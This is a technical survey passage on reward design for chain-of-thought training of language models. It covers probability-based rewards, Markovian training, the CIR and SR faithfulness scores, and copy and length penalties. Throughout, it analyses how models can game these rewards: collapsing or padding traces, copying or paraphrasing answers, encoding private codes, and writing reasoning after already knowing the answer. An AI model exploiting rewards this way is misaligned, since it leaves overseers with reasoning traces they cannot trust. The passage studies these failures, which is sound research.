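| JEPO | $\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \pi(y^* \mid x,z_i)$, over the whole group |

The probability reward comes from VeriFree. It equals the average correctness reward over all the answers the model might sample after a given trace, so it measures the same thing with less noise. JEPO scores the group's traces together and estimates what each one contributed.

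The models were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Two datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, had short answers that a program could check. The other two, Alpaca (general instructions and responses) and NuminaProof (mathematical proofs), had long answers. For comparison, Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained models to produce the reference answers without reasoning.

The results for Qwen on MATH and NuminaProof show the main pattern. For "greedy" accuracy, the model always chooses the most probable token. For "sampled" accuracy, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Lower perplexity on the reference answers is better.

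| Training | MATH greedy | MATH sampled | MATH perplexity | MATH trace tokens | Proof perplexity | Proof trace tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.92 | 222 | 3.27 | 226 |
| Correctness | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.25 | 452 | – | – |
| Probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.85 | 429 | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 1.97 | 420 | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.55 | 381 | 2.77 | 5 |
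| Average log-probability | 56.1 | 42.5 | 1.64 | 372 | 2.78 | 9 |
| JEPO | – | – | – | – | 2.78 | 14 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 18.3 | 12.0 | 1.99 | 5 | 2.77 | 5 |

#### Short, checkable answers

All the rewards work on short answers if the model answers greedily. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that every probability-based reward beat correctness, but on DeepScaleR with Qwen the two log-probability versions scored slightly lower, at 37.9 and 38.1 against 38.3 for correctness. With only two training runs per result, it is safer to treat these scores as equal. On short answers, they tested JEPO only in smaller groups, and it did about as well as plain log-probability.

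Sampling changes the ranking. The model trained on log-probability falls to 44.2 on MATH, while the model trained on correctness stays at 55.4. The logarithm explains the drop. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the probability reward falls by less than 0.01, but the log-probability reward falls by 4.6. A model trained on log-probability therefore learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer, which improves perplexity but makes random sampling more likely to pick a wrong answer.

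Evaluation by sampling may partly explain why the full-trace log-probability did so poorly for Wang and colleagues. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' log-probability training also differed in including a supervised term that directly taught the model the reference answer.

Traces remain substantial in this setting. They shorten and then recover under the log-probability rewards, with no such dip under the correctness and probability rewards. The final lengths follow no consistent order. On DeepScaleR, for example, Qwen's traces averaged 533 tokens with the log-probability reward and 454 with the correctness reward.

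#### Long answers

The probability reward fails on long answers because a model almost never gives one exact text more than a negligible probability. At a perplexity of 2.77, a 200-token proof has a probability below $10^{-88}$, so the differences between traces are too small to learn from. On NuminaProof, Qwen's perplexity and trace length barely changed during training.

Models do learn from the log-probability rewards, but they stop reasoning. Qwen's traces on proofs shrank from 226 tokens to between 5 and 9, including formatting tokens, and its final perplexity was about the same as after supervised training without traces. Average probability and JEPO had much the same result. On Alpaca, Llama's traces shrank from 134 tokens to 14 with the log-probability reward.

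This result is awkward for a developer who wants informative reasoning. The rewards removed reasoning that didn't help, but they also removed nearly everything else, leaving the reader with an answer and no explanation.

The collapse may begin because the untrained models assign lower log-probabilities to correct answers after longer traces. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found this correlation for both short and long answers, so it explains the initial shortening better than the failure to recover. Penalising short traces or keeping the model closer to its starting point prevented the shortening but worsened performance. First training the model to give long answers after a trace kept trace length stable, but performance only matched that of supervised training.

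They suggest that the model may be able to reason internally while writing a long answer, so a separate trace adds little. RLP's success fits this idea, since RLP predicts one token after each thought, and raising the limit on thought length from 64 to 2,048 tokens raised the average from 11.5 to 42.2. But the methods differ in many other ways. Longer training is another possibility, because JEPO's developers trained for about ten times as long and eventually beat supervised training on long answers.

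The Reasoning Reflection Reward gives more weight to the tokens that depend on the reasoning, to try to get a usable signal from long answers. In "The train arrives at 14:20, so you'll have time for lunch", most words are about equally likely after any trace, but the probability of "14:20" differs greatly between good and bad traces. Comparing several traces for the same question shows which tokens vary. The weighting reduces the influence of words that only add noise, but it also favors tokens that vary because some traces state them outright.

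### Cost, noise and the choice of scorer

Scoring a known answer is fast compared with generating text, because the model can process all the answer's tokens in one forward pass. With 8 traces per question and 10 steps per trace, a stepwise method needs about 80 extra scores per question. Wang and colleagues measured a 7.2% increase in training time, from 102 to 109 seconds per update. Estimating the value of a step by sampling continuations, as Singh and colleagues did, takes far more compute. Rewarding the whole trace can save time, since the model doesn't have to write an answer.

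The log-probability of the correct answer is a reasonable substitute for the success rate of sampled continuations, which takes more compute to estimate. Wang and colleagues took 225 unfinished traces on GSM8K, sampled 32 continuations from each, and counted how many reached the correct answer. The log-probability had a rank correlation of 0.62 with this success rate, compared with 0.25 for the step's position in the trace. This makes it useful for ranking many steps, but its error on any one of them can be large.

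Running-maximum rules are especially sensitive to noise because they keep the highest score. Suppose a trace makes no progress but its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. On average, the highest of 10 scores will be about 0.15 nats above the true value, and the highest of 40 about 0.22. A model could therefore get slightly more reward by splitting the same reasoning into more steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and limit it by bounding length.

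Step length also affects accuracy. When Li and colleagues used steps of about 150 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 was 83.6%, compared with 86.5% for steps of 350. Steps of 650 tokens lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 33.9% to 29.0%.

Probability gain also depends on which model computes the score. As with REV, even a perfect derivation scores almost nothing if the scoring model already gave the correct answer a probability near 1. The same derivation would score higher with a weaker scoring model, or with a Markovian reward, which leaves the question out of the scoring model's input. When the model being trained scores its own reasoning, the scores change as it learns, and reasoning that only that model can follow still raises the score. Wang and colleagues point out that a mathematically invalid step can also score well if it makes the correct answer more likely.

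The reference answer can be too narrow. If the stored answer is 8/5, reasoning that makes "1.6" the model's likely answer may score badly. Wang and colleagues had another model write up to five equivalent forms of each answer and used the highest score among them, which raised accuracy on MATH from 60.5% to 61.4%. This is feasible for numbers but not for essays or proofs, where the reference is one of many good answers and useful reasoning may lead to a different one.

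## Rewards that make the answer depend on the reasoning

If a model can answer from the question alone, a probability-gain reward has little effect, and the model can ignore its own trace without losing reward. A developer can prevent this by hiding the question when the model answers, so that it must answer from the trace alone. The developer can instead leave the question visible, measure how much the answer depends on the trace, and add that measurement to the reward.

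### Hiding the question

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, hid the question. They call the method Markovian training, after processes whose next state depends only on the current one. A model reads the question and writes a trace. The program then removes the question, and the same model predicts the answer from the trace. The reward is

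$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(y^* \mid t) - \ln \pi'(y^* \mid t')$$

Here $t$ is the trace, $y^*$ is the correct answer and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained. The second term is the same quantity for $\pi'$, a frozen copy of the original model, given its own trace $t'$.

Suppose the frozen copy gives 14:20 a probability of 0.02 after reading its own trace for the train problem. With made-up probabilities for the trained model, four traces would score as follows:

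| Trace | Probability of 14:20, question visible | Probability of 14:20, question hidden | Markovian reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes is 1 hour 15 minutes. 13:05 plus 1 hour 15 minutes is 14:20. | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| The train arrives at 14:20. | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| Add the journey time to the departure time. | 0.10 | 0.001 | −3.00 |
| The train leaves at 13:05 and takes 75 minutes. | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

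Hiding the question makes the vague plan useless, because the model no longer has times to add. It also makes repeating the question useful, since the model has no other way to get the departure time. But the derivation and the bare announcement still earn the same reward.

Training works much like GRPO. The frozen copy writes only one trace per group, so its score cancels out, like the baseline in RLP. The main difference from GRPO is that the model in training also computes the reward, which gives the gradient two parts:

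$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \ln u_\theta(t \mid q) + \nabla_\theta R\big]$$

In this formula, $u_\theta(t \mid q)$ is the probability that the model writes trace $t$ after reading question $q$. The term containing $u_\theta$ makes good traces more likely. The other term, $\nabla_\theta R$, directly trains the model to predict the correct answer from whatever trace it has written. Removing $\nabla_\theta R$ lowered accuracy on an addition task from 98.0% to 81.0% but raised it on GSM8K from 57.1% to 62.2%.

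A model that both writes and reads the traces could develop a private code, in which an odd choice of words stands for the answer. To discourage this, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 counts against traces that the frozen copy would have been unlikely to write. Viteri and colleagues also capped the trace at 50 tokens for SVAMP (simple word problems) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), 100 for GSM8K, and 150 for addition and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects).

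### Copying the answer into the trace

The reward doesn't distinguish between a trace that derives the answer and one that only states it, so something else has to stop the model from only stating it. Viteri and colleagues rely on limited space when the target text is long and on limited computation when it is short.

In the Wikipedia experiments, the trace was too short to contain the whole answer. The model read 200 tokens of an article, wrote a trace of at most 50, and then had to predict the next 100 tokens from the trace. The trace had room for half of those tokens, but the model hadn't seen them when it wrote the trace, so it could only have copied its own prediction.

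The traces from this task also contain a lot of restatement of the input. For an article on apoptosis, a form of cell death, the trained model wrote a shortened version of the opening sentences. The prompt had asked it to compress the text, and the summary was more useful than the untrained model's remarks about formal style and specialised vocabulary. But a summary of the input adds no new information, so a developer who wants less repetition of the question would need a different reward.

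Answers to questions are usually much shorter than the trace. "14:20" takes up a few tokens, and even the tightest cap on the trace was 50 tokens, so a cap can't stop the model from copying the answer into it. The argument here is that a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, does only a fixed amount of computation per token. If a problem needs more computation than the model can do while reading the question, the model has no answer to copy when it starts writing and has to use the trace to work one out.

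This is convincing for the addition task, which asks for the sum of fifteen numbers between 1 and 99. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the experiments, got 1% of these sums right before training. After training, it added the numbers one at a time in its traces and kept a running total.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested whether a model already had an answer before it began reasoning. The study used a synthetic multi-step task and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations just before the rationale began. The probe was right 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% expected by chance. This fits the argument from computation, although a more powerful probe might have detected the answer.

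### Easy questions

The argument from computation fails when the model can work out the answer while reading the question. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared answers with and without a reasoning trace for 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning raised accuracy by as much as 66.9% on GSM8K but made little or no difference on ARC-Challenge. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

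ARC-Challenge and MMLU are two of the five question sets that Viteri and colleagues used. A capable model already has an answer to many questions in these two sets before it writes anything, and a letter such as "B" fits under the cap. The KL penalty helps little, because the frozen copy can often answer an easy question too and would give that letter a high probability.

As models improve, they can also answer more questions without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition problems without a reasoning trace. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task, in human working time, frontier models can do without written reasoning. This length doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. A task that requires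 written reasoning from one model may therefore not require it from a later one.

A developer can check for early answers before choosing this reward. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a method for yes-or-no questions. It records the model's activations just before the trace begins and averages them separately for the questions the model goes on to answer "yes" and "no". It then scores a new question by how far its activations point in the direction from the "no" average to the "yes" average. If these scores predict the model's eventual answers well, the activations contained information about the answer before the reasoning started.

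### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second version of each model with the same settings but left the question visible when the model answered.

| Test | Before training | Question visible | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| SVAMP | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
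| Addition | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| Average | 19.2 | 70.2 | 66.6 |

Hiding the question lowered the average score by 3.6 points, with nearly all of the drop on GSM8K and MMLU. The differences on the other three tests are within the margin of error.

The large loss on MMLU is some evidence that the model wasn't just copying answers. A model that answers 68.7% of the questions correctly when it sees them could score about the same with the question hidden by writing its chosen letter at the end of the trace. The model trained with the question hidden scored 13 points lower, so it probably had not learned to do this reliably. It may instead have lost track of the answer options, which the trace also has to carry.

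The improvement over the untrained model is harder to interpret. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the set-up itself must have held it back. Sample traces suggest how. One GSM8K question says that the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and asks for the difference. The untrained model restated the problem, set up an equation and hit the cap before solving it. The trained model divided, subtracted and reached 108 within the same cap. On an addition problem, the untrained model filled its trace with general advice, such as starting with the smallest numbers. Training therefore partly taught the model to finish in time, which is useful, but a length penalty could also have taught that.

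The method doesn't work for every model and task. Qwen3 4B improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on addition.

### Damaged traces and other readers

Viteri and colleagues tested whether the models relied on their traces by damaging the traces and measuring how much less likely the correct answer became. They deleted random tokens, replaced characters or digits, or cut text from the front or back, and varied the amount of damage from 20% to 100%. On Wikipedia, the model that couldn't see the original passage lost more log-probability than the one that could, by an average of 0.24 nats at 20% damage and 0.98 at 100%.

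On the question sets, damage lowered the accuracy of the model without the question more than that of the comparison model. The difference was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On addition, the model without the question lost 1.5 points less.

Much of this follows from the design. A model that sees only the trace has to depend on it, and when the damage reaches 100%, it can only guess, while the other model can still read the question. This dependence is also weak evidence of the trace's quality, since a trace consisting only of "14:20" would be as fragile as a trace can be. The addition result is more informative. Both models got about 98% of the sums right with intact traces and lost roughly half of their correct answers when a fifth of the characters changed. When a task needs written working, the model uses its trace even when it can see the question,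 so the bottleneck does not increase its dependence on the trace.

Viteri and colleagues also gave Llama's GSM8K traces to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. As Llama's training went on, its traces made the correct answer more likely for all three. GPT-2 could hardly decode a sophisticated hidden code, so this is good evidence that the traces don't contain one. It isn't evidence against copying, because any model can easily predict 108 when the trace includes "the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds".

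Viteri and colleagues also acknowledge that although the bottleneck makes the trace sufficient for the answer, the model could still work out the answer while reading the question and then write a correct derivation. They think the KL penalty and the cap make this unlikely, but they don't claim that the traces are faithful, and they leave tests with human readers to future work.

### Cutting the trace short

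When the question stays visible, a developer can test whether the answer depends on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning short. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test as "early answering". The researchers had a 175-billion-parameter model write 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tests, then cut each trace after every sentence. At each cut, the model had to answer immediately, and the researchers recorded how often its answer matched the one it gave after the full trace. Their summary score is 0 if cutting never changes the answer and rises the later the model settles on its final answer.

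The score was 0.02 on ARC-Easy, where accuracy was 96% with or without a trace, and 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, where the trace raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. But a model can depend on a trace that barely improves its accuracy. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, had the second-highest score, 0.26, although the trace raised accuracy there by only one point.

Yu and colleagues turned this test into a score fine enough to use as a reward, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its own final answer after only the first $k$ tokens of the trace, and let $p_T$ be that probability after all $T$ tokens. CIR is the average difference between the two:

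$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k \,\|\, p_T)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, treats each probability as a two-way choice between "this answer" and "any other answer". It measures how far each of the two distributions is from their midpoint, using KL divergence, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

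With natural logarithms, it is 0 when the probabilities are equal and at most 0.69.

Suppose a model works through the train problem in three sentences, and the probability of 14:20 is 0.20 after one sentence, 0.90 after two and 0.98 after three. The midpoint of 0.20 and 0.98 is 0.59. The two KL divergences from it are 0.32 and 0.44, so JS is 0.38. For 0.90 and 0.98, JS is only 0.015, and for the full trace it is 0. Cutting after sentences instead of tokens, to keep the example short, CIR is (0.38 + 0.015 + 0)/3, or 0.13. Other traces give very different results:

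| Trace | Probability of 14:20 after each sentence | CIR |
|---|---|---|
| Working, by a model that needs it | 0.20, 0.90, 0.98 | 0.13 |
| The same working, by a model that already knows the answer | 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.001 |
| The answer, then two sentences of filler | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0 |
| Two sentences of filler, then the answer | 0.05, 0.05, 0.98 | 0.36 |

CIR correctly gives a score of zero to a trace that states the answer and then adds padding. But it gives the highest score to filler followed by the answer, because the score depends on how late the answer becomes likely, not on what made it likely. For the same reason, real progress in the early sentences lowers the score.

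A reward that also includes correctness discourages this when the model is guessing, because a model that is only 5% sure of 14:20 would usually guess wrong. The combined reward gives less protection if the model knows the answer but writes something that keeps an early answer unlikely, such as "I haven't worked this out yet." One trace from a model that Yu and colleagues trained with CIR as an extra reward looks a lot like filler followed by an answer. The task was to count the swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The trace contains two long lists of numbers, without showing where they came from, and then the answer 557.

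Cutting a trace removes computation as well as words. Extra tokens can help newer models even when they contain no reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler such as a string of counting numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, whereas Lanham and colleagues had found no gain in an earlier model when they replaced whole traces with rows of dots. If a model can use filler to do computation it doesn't write out, the filler will have a positive CIR even though a reader learns nothing from it. Swapping in another question's trace would help separate the effect of the extra computation from that of the words, because it keeps the extra tokens but changes the content.

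### Checking the trace with a second model

The sufficiency of reasoning (SR) covers the reader's side. A program first deletes every exact match of the model's answer from the trace. A verifier, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments, then reads what is left and works out the answer, once with the question and once without it:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[v(q,\tilde{t}) = v(\tilde{t})\big]$$

Here $\tilde{t}$ is the trace after the deletion and $v$ is the verifier's answer. The score is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. The verifier's instructions are to follow the trace exactly, use no outside knowledge and report when it can't find an answer. As written, the formula also gives a 1 if the verifier finds no answer either time, so an implementation has to count that case as a failure.

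Unlike the Markovian reward, SR uses a different model as the reader and removes the stated answer before that model reads the reasoning. "The train arrives at 14:20" becomes "The train arrives at", which is useless without the question. The three-sentence working still contains enough to derive the answer after the deletion.

Yu and colleagues describe SR as permissive because a strong verifier can fill in missing steps. SR also passes wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. One of their sample traces answers a MATH question about the area enclosed by $y = |x|$ and $y = 3 - |x|$. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. The trace describes a triangle with the wrong corners, multiplies half its base of 6 by its height of 1.5, and also gets 4.5. A verifier following these steps would probably reach 4.5 with or without the question, so the trace would count as sufficient.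 Yu and colleagues correctly present the trace as an example of how training made the reasoning more detailed.

The choice of verifier seems to matter little. Repeating the scoring with GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.97, though both verifiers come from the same company and may make the same mistakes.

### Forty tasks under an outcome reward

Yu and colleagues used both scores to test how ordinary RLVR affects reasoning. They chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzle generators with automatic checkers, leaving out tasks that the starting model nearly always or never solved. For each task, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 20,000 examples, allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning and rewarding only the answer.

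CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, so the model would have given much the same answer on them without most of its trace. Developers therefore can't count on RLVR to improve either score, though these results don't show that it generally damages reasoning, since each score held steady or rose on more than half of the tasks.

CIR and SR reliably rose only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The result was similar on the hardest MATH problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. Tasks with low scores before training also tended to have low scores afterwards, with a correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

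Many of the low-scoring traces are plain restatement. On a small sudoku, the trained model wrote only that it would fill in the grid so that each row, column and block contained every digit once, which restates the puzzle's rules. On futoshiki, another number puzzle, Llama 3.2 3B ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

The obvious explanation is that the model didn't need to reason on these tasks. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained other models to answer without writing a trace. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were on average 5.3 points less accurate than those that didn't. On tasks where at least one score was high, the models that wrote traces were 18 points more accurate. This result is the best support for the two scores, because together they separate the tasks where reasoning helped from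 those where it didn't, even though neither is calculated from accuracy.

Yu and colleagues repeated five tasks with DrGRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by response length, and got very similar traces. On futoshiki and sudoku, the samples from the two methods are practically identical. This suggests that GRPO's extra weight on the words of short traces contributes little to the problem.

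### Starting from expert traces

A model may also write empty traces because it has never learned what useful reasoning on a task looks like. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks where both scores were close to zero, mostly logic puzzles and operations on grids or binary numbers. They had a stronger model, o3-mini, write solutions as if teaching a student. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers, and ran RLVR as before. The table shows approximate averages at the end of RLVR:

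| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Just two examples help a surprising amount. They can't have taught the model eight kinds of puzzle, so they probably got it to carry out a method instead of describing one. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger numbers of them. For a developer with access to a stronger model, a few dozen good traces look like an easy first step, without an extra reward that the model could learn to exploit.

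### Adding the scores to the reward

Without expert traces, a developer can add either score to the outcome reward:

$$R = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad R = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

Yu and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 1. They calculated CIR at ten cut points per trace to save computation. SR takes two calls to an outside model for every trace, so they reduced the number of responses per question from eight to four.

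Each reward raised its own score, as expected, and generally raised the other score too. A model that learned only to stall before answering would gain CIR without gaining SR, so the improvement in SR suggests that stalling wasn't the main thing the models learned. Traces from both kinds of training also contained concrete steps and explicit calculations more often, according to a separate judge model's ratings.

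Final accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone, and this held in three further runs with the CIR reward. The outcome-only model learned faster early on. Yu and colleagues point out that the extra rewards give the model no new information about how to solve a task, so they don't reliably help on tasks where it starts with almost no correct answers. On a bitwise arithmetic problem, the model trained with the SR reward computed three intermediate values in order, then gave a final answer that didn't match the last one. On sudoku, the SR-trained model still wrote little more than the rules.

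### Removing the question from the trace

A model can trivially raise SR by copying the question into its trace, because the verifier then has the question both times. Yu and colleagues therefore added a stricter score, SR−. Before the verifier reads the trace, this version also removes any paraphrase of the question. Judging from the definitions, the two scores should treat traces for the train problem like this:

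| Trace | SR | SR− |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes is 1 hour 15 minutes. 13:05 plus 1 hour is 14:05. 14:05 plus 15 minutes is 14:20. | 1 | 1 |
| The train arrives at 14:20. | 0 | 0 |
| The train leaves at 13:05 and takes 75 minutes. It arrives at 14:20. | 1 | 0 |
| The train gets in at twenty past two in the afternoon. | 1 | 1 |

The models trained with the extra rewards also improved on SR−, so copying the question can't explain the whole gain in SR. Some of the remaining text must have helped the verifier. This is reasonable evidence that the traces improved, but these experiments used SR− only as a measurement. If SR− were also rewarded, training would push the model toward exploiting whatever it misses.

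The last row of the table shows a likely candidate. The program deletes only exact matches of the answer, so an answer in different words remains, and the verifier can recover it with or without the question. SR− can also be too harsh. A good derivation often has to state the given facts before using them. If the program removes "the train leaves at 13:05" as a paraphrase of the question, the next step may no longer make sense.

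Combining the scores would close some of these gaps. Filler followed by "14:20" has a high CIR but fails SR once the program deletes the answer. Copying the question and then stating the answer can pass both CIR and SR, but it fails SR−. However, two sentences of filler followed by "twenty past two in the afternoon" could score well on all three and on the Markovian reward. To catch this, the program would have to remove paraphrases of the answer as well as paraphrases of the question.

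## Penalties for copying, repetition and length

A developer can also lower the reward when a trace copies the answer, repeats itself or runs long. These penalties take little computation and only a few lines of code. But they depend on a trace's wording or length, so a model can often avoid them without reasoning any better.

### Rewarding distance from the answer

The simplest reward of this kind adds a bonus for a trace that differs from the answer:

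$$R_i = r_i + \lambda\, d_i$$

For response $i$, $r_i$ is the outcome reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and $d_i$ is the normalised edit distance between the trace and the final answer. This distance is 0 for an exact copy and at most 1. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose the model writes four responses to the train problem, all with the correct answer "the train arrives at 14:20", and $\lambda$ is 0.5:

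| Trace | Distance | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| So the train arrives at 14:20 | 0.17 | 1.08 | −1.59 |
| 55 minutes reach 14:00 and 20 remain | 1.00 | 1.50 | +0.86 |
| Arrival is at twenty past two | 1.00 | 1.50 | +0.86 |
| The train leaves at 13:05 and takes 75 minutes | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.12 |

The verbatim copy gets a large negative advantage, as intended, but the paraphrased copy gains exactly as much as the real step towards the answer. A paraphrase is usually easier to write than a useful step, so training could easily converge on paraphrases.

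A model can also raise its distance by padding the trace, since a long trace scores close to 1 even if it contains the answer verbatim. A model that copies the five-word answer reaches a distance of 0.75 if it pads the trace to 20 words, and 0.90 if it pads it to 50. Leaving the answer out raises the distance slightly more, so a derivation that ends with the answer, as it should, scores slightly lower than one that stops before it.

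### When a small bonus decides the update

An obvious precaution is to make $\lambda$ small, but GRPO can undo it. When every response in a group is correct, the outcome rewards cancel, and so does $\lambda$:

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda d_i-\lambda\,\mathrm{mean}(d)}{\lambda\,\mathrm{std}(d)}=\frac{d_i-\mathrm{mean}(d)}{\mathrm{std}(d)}$$

A weight of 0.01 therefore gives the same advantages as a weight of 0.5. Many programs add a tiny constant to the denominator, but this matters only when $\lambda$ is also tiny. The bonus makes this group, which would otherwise have contributed nothing, contribute a full-sized update that depends only on edit distance.

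Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies trivial differences. For example, suppose four correct traces have 200 words each. One ends by stating the answer in full and has a distance of 0.975, while the other three never state it and have distances of 0.99. The first trace gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. That is a larger penalty than a wrong answer received in the first GRPO example, where two answers were right and two were wrong, and each wrong one got −1.

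The same problem occurs when every response in a group is wrong, and the bonus trains the model to word its wrong answers differently from its traces.

### Keeping the bonus small

Giving the bonus only to correct answers fixes the all-wrong groups, since every reward in them is zero again. It also keeps a wrong answer from outscoring a right one. If wrong answers could receive the bonus and $\lambda$ were 1.5, a wrong response with a distance of 1.0 would score 1.5, while the correct verbatim copy would score 1.25. But this rule changes nothing in groups where all the responses are correct, and these will become more common as the model improves.

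A threshold replaces the sliding bonus with a fixed penalty for any trace whose distance is below, say, 0.5. Raising the distance from 0.67 to 1.0 then brings no extra reward, and the penalty has no effect once every trace in the group passes. But when all the answers are correct, the size of the penalty still cancels out of the advantage. If one of $G$ correct responses fails the threshold, its advantage is $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −1.73 in a group of four and −3.87 in a group of sixteen.

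Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation solves the scaling problem. This table applies each remedy to the four responses above:

| Trace | Usual GRPO | Threshold of 0.5 | No division, λ = 0.5 | No division, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | −1.59 | −1.73 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| Real step | +0.86 | +0.58 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Paraphrased copy | +0.86 | +0.58 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
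| Restated question | −0.12 | +0.58 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Two published methods that add terms to an outcome reward do not divide by the standard deviation. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, score each sentence separately and subtract the average over all the tokens in the group. Another option is to apply the weight after standardising, as Li and colleagues did by multiplying their normalised step rewards by 0.3.

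These remedies control how strongly the bonus affects training, but not what it rewards. The real step and the paraphrased copy have equal advantages in every column of the table.

### Text after the answer

Much of a long trace can come after the model has reached its answer. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) cut traces after each step, made the model answer at once, and found the earliest step at which this trial answer matched the model's eventual answer. In five reasoning models, tested on five sets of mathematics and science questions, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. *APR* found a similar share, close to 45%, by searching the text for the final answer instead.

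The measurement doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. It also counts a match even if the model then switches to another answer before returning to the first. On a four-option test, a blind guess would match the final answer a quarter of the time. The range therefore probably overstates how much of the text is redundant.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, located the first correct statement of the answer in a reasoning trace. Their program splits the trace into sentences and adds them one at a time from the start. After each addition, a parser extracts a candidate answer and a verifier compares it with the known one. The answer emerges at the first sentence that produces a match. In the three-line working of the train problem, this would be the last sentence, "14:05 plus 15 minutes is 14:20."

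#### Useful checking

Text after this point can't improve an answer that is already correct, but the model writes it without confirmation that the answer is correct, and the same checking would expose a wrong one. The value of checking therefore depends on its effect on all the model's attempts, including those where the early answer is wrong.

Min and colleagues applied two simple stopping rules to complete traces and compared the model's answer at the stopping point with its final answer. One rule stops when the model's confidence in its trial answer exceeds 0.95, and the other when three trial answers in a row agree.

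| Stopping rule | Stops at a wrong answer | Wrong stops that more reasoning would have corrected |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 44% | 42% |
| Three matching answers | 64% | 55% |

Multiplying the two columns suggests that about 19% of the confidence stops and 35% of the agreement stops would have replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one. A stable answer therefore doesn't reliably indicate that the remaining text is useless.

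Min and colleagues' method, PUMA, also requires the reasoning to have become repetitive before it stops the model. It uses an embedding model trained to distinguish steps that make progress from steps that restate or loop. When a step looks redundant next to the one before it, PUMA prompts the model for a trial answer. It stops only if the model is very confident and gives the same answer at the next redundant step, with a fallback for long loops. Across the five models, this removed 26.2% of the tokens without lowering average accuracy. This is much less than the 41–52% of tokens that come after the answer, partly because the thresholds are set cautiously.

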